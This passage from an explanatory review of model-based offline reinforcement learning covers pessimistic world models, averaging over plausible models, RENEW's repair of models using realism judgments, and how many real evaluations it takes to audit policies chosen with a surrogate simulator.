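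The method did poorly on data sets that included expert runs, and very poorly in a set of mazes, where it scored 67, against 378 for the best method that learns without a model. Rigter and colleagues suggest that methods like theirs may be too aggressive in the mazes and run into walls.

The practical version also lacks the theoretical guarantee, because gradient descent may miss the worst plausible model. The lowest value it finds can then exceed the true minimum and even the policy's real value. Local search for $K$ has the same weakness.

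Pessimism can make an agent choose the worse option even when the method works perfectly. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* gives an example with two options, where the recordings contain only tries of the first, which succeeds half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always picks the first option. If the second succeeds 90% of the time, the agent gets about 50 successes in 100 tries and never finds out that it could have had nearly 90.

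The same paper proposes averaging over plausible models instead of taking the worst one. An agent trained this way learns to test the unseen option briefly and keep whichever turns out better, so it loses a little if the unseen option is worse and gains a lot if it is better. Across 33 data sets, the approach was about as good as the leading pessimistic methods and had the best results to date on seven. It worked best on low-quality data, where the recorded behaviour leaves the most room for improvement. It isn't suitable if a single failed test could destroy the robot.

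### Repairing the model

One can also try to correct a model where it may be wrong, instead of avoiding those places. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) does this without collecting new recordings. It relies on people's ability to easily spot gross errors, such as a robot passing through a wall, even if they couldn't control the robot themselves.

The method shows a judge two short simulated clips and asks which is more realistic. It is important not to ask which clip shows better performance, because the robot that cuts through the wall reaches the goal sooner and the judge might prefer it. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the log-likelihood that the world model gives to clip $\sigma$, training assumes that the judge prefers clip $\sigma_0$ to clip $\sigma_1$ with probability

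$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0)-\ell(\sigma_1))}}.$$

Fitting this formula to the judge's answers raises the likelihood of realistic transitions relative to unrealistic ones.

Each answer carries so little information that learning a model from scratch took about a million answers to match the accuracy of learning from 1,000 recorded transitions. To repair a model, the method therefore trains several models and uses questions about the places where they disagree most. In 10×10 mazes, 1,600 answers to these targeted questions raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were about random places. Targeted questions also improved the model in the puzzle game Sokoban, where random ones made it worse.

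In these experiments, a program rather than a human judged each clip by comparing it with the true next state, so the answers contained no mistakes. The environments were also small, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors, not whether planners chose better policies. If all the models are confidently wrong about a wall in the same way, they won't disagree there, and the method is unlikely to query it. A search for a confusing model might produce better questions, since it looks for changes that would alter a decision, but no one has tested combining the two.

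### Auditing the winner

The most direct check is to run the chosen policy in the real world. This works, but Ma and Zhao prove that confirming a surrogate model's answer to one close comparison takes as many real evaluations as settling the comparison without the surrogate. An audit saves real evaluations only if it covers many later decisions.

Such an audit has to test the policies that the planner selects, not random ones. If a simulator badly overrates one policy in 1,000, a random audit will rarely find the problem, but a planner that picks the top scorer from 1,000 candidates could choose an overrated policy up to 63% of the time. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend repeating the whole selection by drawing a pool of candidates, using the model to pick one and testing that pick. About 300 picks without a failure show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of picks fail.

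In one of their experiments, two models built the same way overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When each was used to choose from pools of 1,000, one never picked an overrated candidate and the other always did. An audit result therefore applies only to the model tested, and it no longer holds if anyone retrains that model or changes the candidates. These experiments involved tuning machine-learning systems rather than controlling robots, but the reasoning about selection is the same.

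Screening with a model that has passed an audit can greatly reduce the number of real evaluations needed. In a search for good neural-network designs, it took 25 times fewer per certified design, or 14 times fewer for a campaign of 100 designs after counting the audit and the training data. Certifying the best option in a fixed list is much harder. On one task, 340 evaluations were enough for good recommendations, but certifying a near-optimal choice took about 480,000.

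Ariq and Ahmad had the same difficulty with world models. Their procedure uses real runs to correct the simulator's value gaps, and it eliminates a policy only when a confidence interval shows that another is better. The intervals were almost always valid, but they were usually too wide to certify a decision. With eight audits, the procedure certified 13.2% of its decisions on the cheetah task and none on the walker task. With two or four audits, it certified none on either task.

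This follows from the formula for the intervals, which must hold for every pair of policies and every possible stopping time. With eight candidates and a 5% chance of error, eight audits leave a margin of about 1.6 times the simulator's largest possible error in any gap. Cutting the margin to a tenth of that error would take more than 3,000 audits of each pair. At that point, it may be better to ignore the simulator. On the walker task, the simulator helped the procedure choose better policies when there were few real runs, but with eight audits, a method that used only real runs did better.
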